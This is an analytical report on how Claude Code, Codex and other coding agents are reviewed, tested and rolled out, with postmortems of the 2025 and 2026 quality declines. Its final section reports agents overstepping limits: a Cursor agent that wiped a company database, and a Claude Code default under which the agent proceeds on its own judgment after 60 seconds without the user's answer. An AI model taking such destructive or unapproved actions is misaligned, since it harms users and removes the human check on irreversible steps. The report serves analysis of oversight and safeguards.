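Coding agents write most of the code in both products. The Codex team estimated in February 2026 that Codex had generated more than 90% of the desktop app's code. At Anthropic, an agent called Claude Tag, which works from the company's Slack channels, was responsible for 65% of the product engineers' accepted pull requests by July. People can't read code as fast as agents produce it, and Sottiaux said the next bottleneck was checking that the code is correct. Both companies now use AI for much of that checking.

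Sottiaux told Software Engineering Daily that Codex reviews every pull request at OpenAI and catches critical flaws daily. The Codex team trained a special model to do these reviews. He told Gergely that about nine in ten of the model's comments identify a real problem, a rate he considers equal to or slightly better than that of human reviewers.

This figure measures the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct and doesn't count the faults it misses. If a batch of changes contains 50 faults and the reviewer makes ten comments, nine of them correct, it scores 90% but misses 41 faults. The team trained its model to avoid unhelpful comments, which keeps engineers from ignoring it but probably also keeps it from reporting some faults it detects with low confidence. To judge how well the model stops faulty code, one would need to know the share of real faults it catches. Many of the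 team's engineers still reviewed code themselves in February 2026, according to Ambrosino.

Anthropic's team has gone further in replacing human reviewers. An automated reviewer checks every pull request to Claude Code. A named person, the code owner, must also approve any change to the most critical parts, which Shihipar said include the system prompt. Changes to what Wu called the "outer layers" of the product increasingly get only the automated review.

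Wu said the team took more than six months to reach this point. At first a person reviewed everything. The team then looked for groups of files in which the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues, and stopped requiring human review for those files. When something goes wrong after release, the team finds the pull requests that caused it, improves the reviewer so that it would catch them, and adds them to an eval set. Every later version of the reviewer has to pass that set, which should prevent it from missing the same problems again.

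This is a careful way to extend trust, and better than removing people everywhere at once. Its weak point is the 100% score, which counted only the issues somebody had found, so a fault that both the human and the automated reviewer missed did not lower it. Once people stop reading those files, the main remaining evidence of a missed fault is an incident that has already affected customers. The eval set also grows one failure at a time, so it protects best against failures that resemble earlier ones. Having people review a random sample of the outer-layer changes would take little effort and show how much the automated reviewer was still missing.

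Where the core ends also matters a lot. Wolff's change to the storage of old conversations stopped the whole program from starting on some computers, even though that storage sounds like an outer layer. Claude models also write most of the changes and review them, so author and reviewer may share blind spots. Two engineers trained on the same team have this problem too, though they usually differ more than two copies of a model.

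System prompts need another kind of check, because even an expert can't tell from reading a sentence how it will change an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's team runs a set of outside evals and a larger internal set. The evals mainly test whether Claude Code can finish a fully described task and pass its tests. The team is adding evals for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue, or suggesting that the user go to bed. Wu acknowledged that the evals don't give the team complete confidence in a prompt change. The team also has more to test now that each model has its own system prompt. The newest models use one that is 80% shorter.

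The sample-size formula for canary groups also applies to evals. If a company runs 200 separate tasks once on each version, and the old version completes 80% of them, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 12 percentage points. It will usually miss a fall of three points. Running the same tasks on both versions, and repeating them, makes the comparison more precise, but extra repetitions don't reveal problems in kinds of work that the tasks leave out.

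OpenAI has tried even looser checks on a separate product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a program, still in beta testing, with roughly one million lines of code, all written by Codex. Three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Human review was optional, and when a test failed erratically, the team often reran it later rather than block the change. Lopopolo justifies this by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but says the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes more slowly.

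That reasoning fits a program used by a few hundred of the company's own staff and some outside testers. In the earlier cost model, a fault in such a program does little harm and a repair reaches everyone quickly. With millions of outside users, the correction is just as easy for the engineers to write, but the fault does much more harm to customers. The speed also created extra work for the engineers, who at one point spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that the agents had written, until they automated much of the cleanup.

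### What staff use can show

Wu said that using retention to judge whether a feature is ready gives every engineer a clear goal and improves quality, since "if the feature isn't polished, people will churn". Willison found the idea convincing.

Retention measures what people do, which is often more reliable than their opinions or a manager's instincts. Wu's example was remote control, which lets a programmer steer an agent on their laptop from a phone. She did not see the point of it, because she started her own tasks in the cloud. After its release, many people told her that they left their laptops plugged in at night and ran Claude Code from the couch. A product manager who trusted her own taste might have cancelled it. A retention bar also forces the team to wait, because three-week retention can't be measured until three weeks have passed.

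Staff enthusiasm was a good guide to customer demand for Claude Code itself. When Cherny's team gave it to Anthropic's engineers in November 2024, about 20% used it on the first day and half by the fifth. Some people at the company wanted to keep it as an internal tool. Cherny recalls in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that the graph of daily users was "vertical" for days, which persuaded the team that they should release it. But OpenAI's staff also liked the cloud version of Codex in 2025, and outside developers mostly ignored it. Popularity with staff is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that customers will want a feature.

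Retention is weaker evidence that a feature will work for users. A person may keep using something that fails one time in 20 if the other 19 are useful enough. Anyone whose computer can't run it will probably drop out early, and the team will see slightly lower retention without learning that a crash was the cause. Faults that nobody notices don't reduce retention at all. For example, an agent that leaves a security hole in one program in 1,000 would still have very satisfied users.

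Anthropic's staff also resemble each other more than its customers do. In Wolff's second story, they quickly found a fault that affected nearly everyone, but were little help in finding the many that affected a few people each. He had changed how Claude Code runs commands on a computer, and the first internal version ignored each user's own shortcuts and settings. Colleagues told him within about a day that it was unusable, and he spent three weeks working out a replacement with them. Then, over about seven months, customers with more unusual set-ups kept finding new ways for it to fail.

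The SQLite fault was of the second kind. When an audience member asked whether the team had tested on different operating systems, Wolff replied that its coverage was limited, partly because Anthropic's strict security rules make it hard to set up a Windows machine. He added that the developers' own computers had given little sign of the problem. Copies that would not start also could not send Anthropic automatic data about the failure. Problems with accented letters and double-width characters likewise appeared only when people in other countries began to use the product.

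Even a large company has too few staff to find rare faults. If 2,000 employees each ran five sessions a day, they would produce 140,000 sessions in two weeks. If none of those sessions had a destructive failure, the true rate would be below about one in 47,000, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At 10 million customer sessions a day, a rate near that limit would still mean more than 200 destructive failures daily. The employees' sessions could reveal a three-point fall in the success rate within a day, but only if half the employees stayed on the old version for comparison. In 2025 everyone at Anthropic was using the newest internal version, which left no one on the old version for such a comparison.

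Staff may not be testing the same product that customers use. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's employees missed the faults of spring 2026 partly because they were using different builds from customers. OpenAI has a similar problem. According to Sottiaux, some of its heaviest Codex users maintain their own modified copies. Their complaints are valuable, but their copies may lack the code that will fail for other users.

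The retention bar applies only to features that people can choose to use. If the team shortens the system prompt or lowers the default reasoning effort, every user gets the change, so there is no separate group of adopters whose retention the team could measure. The team therefore relies almost entirely on evals, code owners and staged rollouts to check these changes, which can do the most widespread damage.

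The retention bar is still useful for deciding whether a feature deserves a place in the product, and it probably spares customers a lot of clutter. Wu's team also shows features to early customers, who bring some of the variety that staff lack. To test reliability, the team would need a second bar, such as a maximum rate of crashes and undone edits in a random canary group, with separate results for each operating system.

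### Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Google uses release channels for part of the testing that Anthropic does with its staff. In 2025 the public instructions for Gemini CLI described nightly, preview and stable channels. A preview version came out every Tuesday, with a warning that it might contain regressions, and became the stable version a week later, along with any fixes. Volunteers could therefore try planned changes for about a week before the stable release, though they had less time with late fixes. Since Gemini CLI's code is public, outsiders could also see what was in each version.

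GitHub releases products in two stages, public preview and general availability. Its Copilot coding agent, which works on a task in the cloud and returns a pull request, entered public preview in May 2025 and became generally available that September. For those four months, its users were customers who had accepted an unfinished product. Companies can block preview features for their staff, and their administrators generally have to approve a new model before employees can select it. GitHub often announces that a new model will roll out gradually. It also publishes monthly availability reports that explain outages, including Copilot's. These reports are a narrower kind of postmortem than Anthropic's, because an outage is much easier to define than a decline in the quality of an agent's code.

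Cursor lets users of its editor opt into early access to new versions, but it has handled Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit, very differently. Tab was answering more than 400 million requests a day when Cursor described how it trained the model in September 2025. The company released a new version of the model to users, recorded which suggestions they accepted or rejected, and used the results to train the next version. Each round took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

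Each release in this method is also an experiment, and users supply the training data as they work. A bad version should not last long, because a better one replaces it within hours. But at 400 million requests a day, a version that served everyone for two hours would answer about 33 million requests. Acceptance has the same weakness as retention. If a programmer accepts a plausible suggestion that contains a subtle error, the system records a success, and the training encourages more suggestions like it. The risk is smaller for Tab than for an agent that works alone for hours, because the programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

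The table compares the five products. Practices change quickly, so the dates matter. "Not established" means only that the sources above don't settle the point.

| Product | Public release cadence | First audience | Staged rollout | User control over updates | Published postmortems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About one version each weekday (2025 and 2026) | Anthropic staff, then some early customers (July 2026) | Feature flags; soak periods and gradual rollouts promised in April 2026 | Latest or stable channel; approved version range; option to stop fetching flags | September 2025 and April 2026 |
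| Codex | Every few days (February 2026) | OpenAI staff | New server connection on one model before others (February 2026) | Installation through package managers; users can modify the open-source code | Not established |
| Gemini CLI | Nightly builds; weekly preview and stable versions (2025) | Users of the nightly and preview channels | About a week in preview before stable | Choice of three channels | Not established |
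| GitHub Copilot | Varies by product | Public preview users | Gradual rollout of many new models | Administrators can block previews and new models | Monthly reports on outages |
| Cursor | Tab model updated every few hours during training (2025) | Early-access users of the editor | Not established | Choice of early access | Not established |

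## What caused the declines that Claude Code and Codex users reported?

Claude Code users began to complain in March 2026 that the agent had become careless and forgetful, although Anthropic routinely used staff testing, evals and automated review. In a postmortem on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning, and a limit on the length of its messages. OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found several small causes rather than one large one. Both companies investigated themselves, but outsiders can check their accounts against release notes and, for Codex, public code. These checks reveal an error in Anthropic's dates and a Codex fault that OpenAI missed.

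### The lower default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and that it used up their allowance. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Its release notes called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

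Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. In early April, Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny on the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote that a dialog had announced the new default and let users opt out. Many people evidently missed the dialog or didn't understand it. One user replied that they had learned of the change only after the quality of the work collapsed, and that they had lost perhaps a day. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium.

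An average eval score can hide a large loss on difficult work. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and the model completes them equally well at either setting, but its success rate on the hard ones falls from 60% to 40%. The overall score drops by only two points, but someone who uses the agent mainly for hard problems sees a drop of about 20 points. These users are probably also the most likely to complain in public.

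Anthropic restored high effort for only some customers on 7 April, the date given in its postmortem. The release notes for version 2.1.94 list these as API-key, Team and Enterprise users, along with people who use the models through other companies' clouds. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got the change in version 2.1.117 on 22 April. According to Anthropic's notes for that version and its weekly digest, *Releases v2.1.114 → v2.1.119*, their default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 "is now high (was medium)". For these subscribers, the lower default lasted up to 49 days instead of 34 and ended two days after the date by which Anthropic said all three problems were resolved.

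Pro and Max subscribers pay a flat price, so extra thinking costs Anthropic money without increasing its revenue. This may be why these subscribers waited longest, though Anthropic has not given a reason.

### Reasoning lost after a break

On 26 March Anthropic released a change intended as a small saving. With every request, the harness resends the conversation, including the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The servers store the results of processing this text to avoid repeating the work, a technique called prompt caching. If a user takes a break of more than an hour, the servers discard the stored results to make room for others, and they have to process the whole conversation again when the user sends the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives Cherny's extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which one message after a break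 could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

Since the servers had to start again anyway, the engineers decided that when a user came back, the harness could leave out the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it left out old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request carried an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

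A programmer might spend the morning working with the agent on a payment system. The agent finds two functions that look like duplicates, determines that they round different currencies differently, and keeps both. After lunch, the programmer asks for a small change. The agent still has access to the files and its own edits, but not to its reasoning for keeping both functions, so it may now merge them. If the programmer sends another message while the agent is using a tool, the agent also loses its reasoning about the current task. Users described the results as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

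The bug also used up users' allowances faster. Servers can reuse stored work from an earlier request only up to the point where the new request differs. Each request lacked reasoning that the previous one had contained, so the servers had to reprocess more of the conversation. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of the program's parts and of the whole, and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. One, which ran only for staff, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug on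 10 April, after 15 days.

To catch this bug, a test would have had to simulate an idle hour, resume the session and continue for several turns. A test of only the first turn would have passed, because the harness was supposed to drop old reasoning at that point.

Idle sessions are the normal way to work for some of Anthropic's most active customers, although the company called such sessions a corner case. Willison had 11 open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Anthropic has not published how many sessions the bug affected.

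The team also had an alert that might have caught the fault. In February, Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic engineer as saying that the team ran alerts on the share of requests that reuse stored work, and declared an incident if that share fell too low. But if the affected sessions produced 2% of requests, losing all caching in them would lower the overall share by at most two percentage points. The fault would have been much easier to see in a separate figure for sessions resumed after an hour.

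After the repair, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests again. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when running on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose those pull requests because it knew they contained a bug, so the result doesn't show how many false warnings the reviewer would raise on harmless changes. Engineers who get too many warnings stop reading them.

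### The limit on words

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, writes more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The engineers tried several ways to reduce the length, including a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. They tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regression in their evals, and released it with the model.

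Shorter messages can lead to worse code because an agent's messages become part of the conversation it reads at the next step. Suppose the agent finds that a test passes only because the date is fixed, that a second function has the same flaw, and that the documentation is wrong. It can't explain all of this in 25 words, so it leaves out a finding and may later fail to act on it. This mechanism is plausible, but Anthropic has not reported testing it.

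While investigating the complaints, the engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evals on each version. One eval showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after adding it, and said it had reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks the eval contained or whether the 3% drop was in percentage points. If it was, and the normal success rate is about 80%, detecting the drop reliably would take thousands of runs, as in the earlier canary example. Anyone who tests many lines on many evals will also see some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop, and removing one line was an easy precaution either way.

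The length limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had written it to correct a habit of Opus 4.7. Users had no easy way to learn about the limit. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than 30 changes in the main release of 16 April, including a new colour theme option, but does not mention it.

InfoQ reports that after the withdrawal, a Reddit user found that the system prompt still included instructions to be "short and concise". This wording differs from the numerical limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits but kept another instruction with a similar purpose.

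### Why separate faults looked like a general decline

Each change affected different people at different times. An Enterprise user who started a new session for every task would see the agent improve on 7 April, when high effort returned, and get worse on 16 April with the length limit. Since a new model arrived the same day, the user might well blame the model. A Max subscriber who left sessions open overnight would have medium effort throughout this period, and until 10 April the agent would also lose its reasoning. A company that used the API with its own harness would notice nothing all spring. If these three compared their experiences online, they would disagree about whether anything was wrong, when it began and whether Anthropic had fixed it.

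Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, when only the default effort setting had changed. At first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its staff reproduced the problems. Its early public explanations were partly right, which may have delayed the search for other causes. In early April, Cherny posted a recommendation that anyone who wanted more thinking use high effort. This was good advice about the default, but the reasoning bug was still active, and raising the effort setting would not have restored the reasoning that the harness was discarding.

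One complaint from this period pointed to a second cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who described two weeks of frustrating sessions and found the agent "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default can't explain problems at maximum effort. The timing fits the reasoning bug, although Papailiopoulos doesn't say in the quotation whether his sessions had been idle.

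Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published the most detailed outside evidence, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that from late February into early March the agent read fewer files before editing, made more mistakes, and stopped too early more often. Laurenzo linked these changes to a fall in how much the model was thinking.

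Cherny disputed part of the analysis. In February, Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default, so the session files on users' computers no longer contained it. Someone who measured reasoning from those files could wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less. This objection to the thinking measurements is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of files an agent reads before an edit, which doesn't depend on what the program displays. The behavioural findings are therefore stronger evidence than the claims about thinking.

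InfoQ considers Laurenzo's symptoms a close match for the three causes Anthropic identified. But the decline in Laurenzo's analysis began in late February, before any of the three changes, so they can't explain why it started. Cherny mentioned an earlier change that might be relevant. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own thinking instead of working within a fixed budget. Anthropic's postmortem does not name this change as a cause, and it may have been harmless.

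Estimates of the size of the decline are also weak. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who put the fall in the quality of Claude's code at 47%, based on the firm's own tracking of defects and completed tasks. The article does not explain how the firm combined these into one figure. It also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models, which is almost no change. Anthropic's 3% figure covers one eval and one of the three faults.

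Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power. The company was short of it, and told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose. Lower effort and shorter messages both save computing power and make the product faster, so it is hard to tell from outside which motive led to those changes. Deliberate saving is a poor explanation for the reasoning bug, however, because the bug made the affected sessions use more computing power.

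### Which controls fit which fault

The lost reasoning was a bug, but the engineers chose the lower default deliberately, and their evals had measured the loss in quality. They wrongly judged that users would accept that loss in return for speed. More testing for errors would not have changed that decision, but a randomised trial comparing the two settings on hard tasks, or asking users which they preferred, might have. The default also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that newer model uses medium effort by default in the API.

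The reasoning bug involved no tradeoff between speed and quality, because no one wanted the harness to discard reasoning on every turn. The engineers deliberately instructed the model to follow a length limit, but the effect on its coding surprised them.

In the postmortem, Anthropic promised several controls. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation. The table compares the promised controls with the faults that prompted them.

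| Promised control | Likely effect on the faults of spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version | Removes the staff-only experiment that helped hide the reasoning bug, but the display change hid it in the public version too |
| The automated reviewer sees more code repositories | In the later test, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug with this help |
| Broad evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, and tests of individual lines | Would probably have caught the length limit |
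| New tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | Make it easier to trace a decline to a particular line |
| Guidance that a change written for one model should apply only to that model | Would have spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the length limit |
| Soak periods, broader evals and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Could have shown how users reacted to the default before everyone had it |
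| Explanations of product decisions on X and GitHub | Would have told more people about the default |

The promised soak periods and gradual rollouts apply only to changes that could reduce the model's intelligence in exchange for something else, so a harmful change could skip them if nobody recognises the risk in advance. The engineers regarded the change that caused the reasoning bug as an efficiency improvement. A rule that covered every change to what the model sees would be easier to apply, although it would slow down many harmless releases.

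The guidance about particular models is also fairly weak, because Anthropic added it to a file of instructions that Claude reads when it works on the code. An agent or engineer can overlook an instruction, whereas an automatic check can block the release. Related bugs continued to appear. A single version in September 2026 fixed eight faults that discarded stored work or reasoning, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026).

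### Faults in the serving machines

Anthropic had a similar episode in August and September 2025, caused by faults in its servers. From 5 August, the software that distributes requests sent some of them to machines set up for a much longer context window. This error affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

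In its postmortem that September, Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of machine. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends so many. If every message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 36 would have about a 30% chance of being affected. The actual errors were clustered because a conversation that reached a wrong machine usually stayed there. As a result, some users had consistently bad experiences while others had no problems.

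Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One was a faulty configuration that occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other affected how the servers pick the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround had hidden this flaw since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

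Anthropic was already testing server changes on small canary groups, but this didn't reveal these bugs, partly because the evals were too noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had submitted them. Anthropic promised more sensitive evals, continuous evals on the machines that serve customers, and better tools for following up on complaints. Detailed community reports helped isolate the bugs, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident.

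### Codex and its many small causes

Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's staff had not noticed a decline when using Codex themselves, and the product's main usage figures did not show one. But in late October the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. On 31 October, Sottiaux (signing as Tibo, 2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the engineers had found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

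OpenAI's Codex team first updated the feedback command so that users could classify a problem and engineers could trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the machine that had served it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as outside customers.

The engineers then removed more than 60 feature flags and started removing another 80. Flags make each release safer, but they accumulate, and 60 independent on/off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations of settings, too many for any company to test. One setting can also hide a fault in another part of the product, as the two experiments that concealed Anthropic's reasoning bug did.

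OpenAI looked for bad hardware by training statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from one hour to the next. The predictors included the type of machine, the version of the program, the time of day and the user's plan. In evals on each type of machine, Codex did slightly worse on some older hardware, and the statistical models gave some support to that finding. OpenAI took those machines out of service. The evals are the better evidence, because testing so many predictors will usually turn up a few associations by chance.

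Another cause was compaction, which happens when a conversation almost fills the context window. The model writes a summary, the harness clears the conversation, and work continues from the summary. In a long session this can happen several times, with each new summary drawing on an earlier one, so a detail such as "don't change the old invoice format" may survive the first summary but be lost in the second. In OpenAI's evals, results got worse as the number of compactions in a session rose, and more sessions used compaction over time. A user whose sessions had grown longer could therefore have seen a decline without any new fault in the software. OpenAI changed how repeated summaries worked and added a warning advising people to start new conversations.

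File edits caused a rarer but more alarming problem. Codex normally changes a file by writing a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. If the patch contains an error, the harness has the model try again. Sometimes the model instead deleted the file and wrote a new one. This works if both steps succeed, but the file is lost if the user interrupts the agent between them. OpenAI planned to restrict risky sequences of edits and to train later models to avoid them.

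The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output has the right structure. The bug pushed the model into unfamiliar sequences of tokens, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. One English answer about a software project ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Such a fault would barely change an overall success rate. If it caused 0.25% of sessions to fail, a success rate of 80% would fall to 79.8%, and a comparison would need about 630,000 sessions per group to detect the difference. A check for unexpected languages would need about 1,200 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Anthropic had added a test for unexpected characters to its release process the month before, after the Thai and Chinese characters appeared.

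The Codex team ruled out several possible causes. It reviewed more than 100 pull requests to the API and found two extra line breaks in what the model received, which made no difference. It also ran evals on web search and two months of prompt changes and found no problem with either. Response times had improved, although some users found Codex slower. The model sometimes repeated a command with a longer time limit on each attempt. Customers were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and eval results were better with simpler setups.

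OpenAI did not estimate how much of the reported decline each cause explained. Complaints continued after the investigation. One user in *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, was using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Some users in the thread describe freezes and others poor results, so a single cause is unlikely.

### The fault that the Codex investigation missed

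One serious fault was already in Codex during the October investigation and remained until January 2026. It involved environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to programs. Some of them list the folders where a program can find shared libraries, such as fast mathematical routines or the software that controls a graphics chip. Codex runs each command as a separate program, called a subprocess, which would normally receive the same settings as the user's terminal.

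On 30 September 2025, OpenAI's engineers merged a security measure that removed these library settings as soon as Codex started, because an attacker can use such settings to make a program load malicious code. Every subprocess then started without them. Many programs did not need the settings, but others could not find the fast library without them, so they used a slow one or ran on the main processor instead of the graphics chip. Users saw correct results and no error message, but had to wait much longer.

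In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside user, dates the first affected release to 1 October. In Fitch's test, a mathematical task took 0.24 seconds with the settings and 2.71 seconds without them, about 11 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but gives no measurements to support that range. Fitch filed a detailed report on GitHub on 8 January, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

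OpenAI's records confirm Fitch's main points. In the explanation attached to its fix, OpenAI cites Fitch's report and an earlier one, and acknowledges that it had added the measure because it seemed prudent, not in response to a known security problem. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanks Fitch for the investigation and confirms slowdowns of more than ten times, which its official changelog also reports. The notes do not support the larger range, or Fitch's claim that the fault was the main obstacle to getting Codex to control other agents. Fitch also claims to have "shipped the upstream fix", but the notes list an OpenAI engineer as its author.

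The public code shows why developers could miss the fault. Codex removed the library settings only in release builds, which customers receive, and not in the debug builds that programmers use while working on Codex. In December 2025, an OpenAI engineer had fixed a crash in the same security code and noticed that it occurred in a release build but not in a development build. The fix left the removal of the library settings in place.

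During the October investigation, OpenAI ran evals on every version of the terminal program from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the fault first appeared in 0.43. OpenAI found no regression, presumably because its test computers or tasks did not depend on the missing settings.

The complaints began two weeks before the fault, so it can't have started them, and it affected only people with certain setups. But it might explain part of the slowness, because a command that takes ten times as long is more likely to exceed its time limit, and the agent may then retry with a longer limit. OpenAI observed this pattern in October and attributed it to the persistence it had trained into the model. The fault could explain the pattern in some sessions and the trained persistence could explain it in others.

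### What the engineers did not see

The table lists the faults with known dates. For faults in an installed program, the last date is when the company released or merged the fix, but some users would have updated later.

| Fault | Dates | Duration | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong machines | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 days | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
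| Foreign characters in Claude's answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 days | Number not published |
| Wrong choice of tokens by Claude | 26 August to 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 or 17 days | Number not published |
| Library settings missing in Codex | 1 October 2025 to 9 January 2026 | 100 days | Users whose programs needed the settings |
| Medium effort by default in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026, or 22 April for Pro and Max | 34 or 49 days | Most users kept the default |
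| Reasoning lost in Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days | Some sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Length limit in Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days | Users of three models |

A cautious customer could have avoided only some of these declines. Claude Code's stable channel runs a week behind, which might have spared its users the length limit entirely if the line that set it was part of the installed program. The reasoning bug lasted twice as long as that delay, so stable users would have encountered it a week later unless the affected releases were deliberately skipped.

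OpenAI's staff, like Anthropic's, were using something different from the public product. They had a separate setup until late October, and programmers working on Codex also used debug builds. Giving employees the public version removes most of this difference, but it doesn't make them work like customers. OpenAI's staff had been on the public setup for more than two months when Fitch reported the missing settings, but they probably had few computers with the kind of scientific software that needed those settings.

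Evals have a similar limitation because a typical one gives the agent a new task in a fresh conversation on a standard computer. The faults in these cases appeared after an hour's break, after the conversation had been summarized several times, on particular servers or on unusual computers, so running more ordinary tasks would not have exposed them. To catch such faults, developers would have to build evals that resume old sessions, fill the context window more than once and run on machines set up like their customers'.

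User reports were decisive in every case, but general complaints led to slow progress. Users had been telling Anthropic that Claude Code was worse for about a month before it found the reasoning bug, and it credited those who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. OpenAI made progress once it could connect a complaint to a specific conversation and machine. Fitch's report included a short test that printed the library settings inside and outside Codex, so any engineer could confirm the fault in a minute. The fault had lasted 99 days by then, and OpenAI merged the fix on day 100.

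## What happens when an update changes what an agent may do unasked?

The faults behind the complaints about Claude Code and Codex mostly made the agents' work worse or slower, and users could discard that work and do it again. But a coding agent runs commands on the user's own computer, often with the user's passwords and access keys, so it can also make mistakes that can't be undone this way, such as deleting files, changing a live database or publishing private code. Rolling back the update changes how the agent behaves afterward but doesn't restore anything it has deleted.

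The damage may also be complete before anyone can step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. (The article mistakes Cursor for an Anthropic product, so its details deserve some caution.) A company can turn off a feature flag within minutes, but only after it learns that something is wrong. Customers therefore need protection before the agent acts, such as a backup, restricted access, or a pause in which a person can refuse the action. An update that removes the pause needs more care than most larger changes, even if it is only a few lines of code.

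### When should an agent wait for an answer?

Suppose an agent needs to ask a question just after its user has gone to bed, and waiting until morning would lose the user two hours of progress. If the agent guesses the answer and continues, the expected loss is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the time needed to fix the mistake.

An agent choosing between two charting libraries might guess wrong 40% of the time. Switching libraries takes an hour, so guessing loses 24 minutes on average and the agent should continue. An agent judging whether a database is a test copy that it can erase might be right 98% of the time. But if erasing the real database would lose the company 500 hours of work, guessing loses ten hours on average. The agent should wait, even though it is much less likely to be wrong about the database, because the possible loss is 500 times as large.

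A rule based on elapsed time ignores both how accurate the agent's guess is and how much harm a wrong guess could do. A minute of silence from the user doesn't improve the first or give any information about the second.

### The 60-second default

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets the agent stop and ask the user a multiple-choice question. The agent used to wait indefinitely for an answer. From version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, it continued by itself if nobody answered within 60 seconds. *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (Alders, 2026) reproduces a message from one of the author's sessions, in which the agent assumed the user had stepped away and went ahead with its "best judgment".

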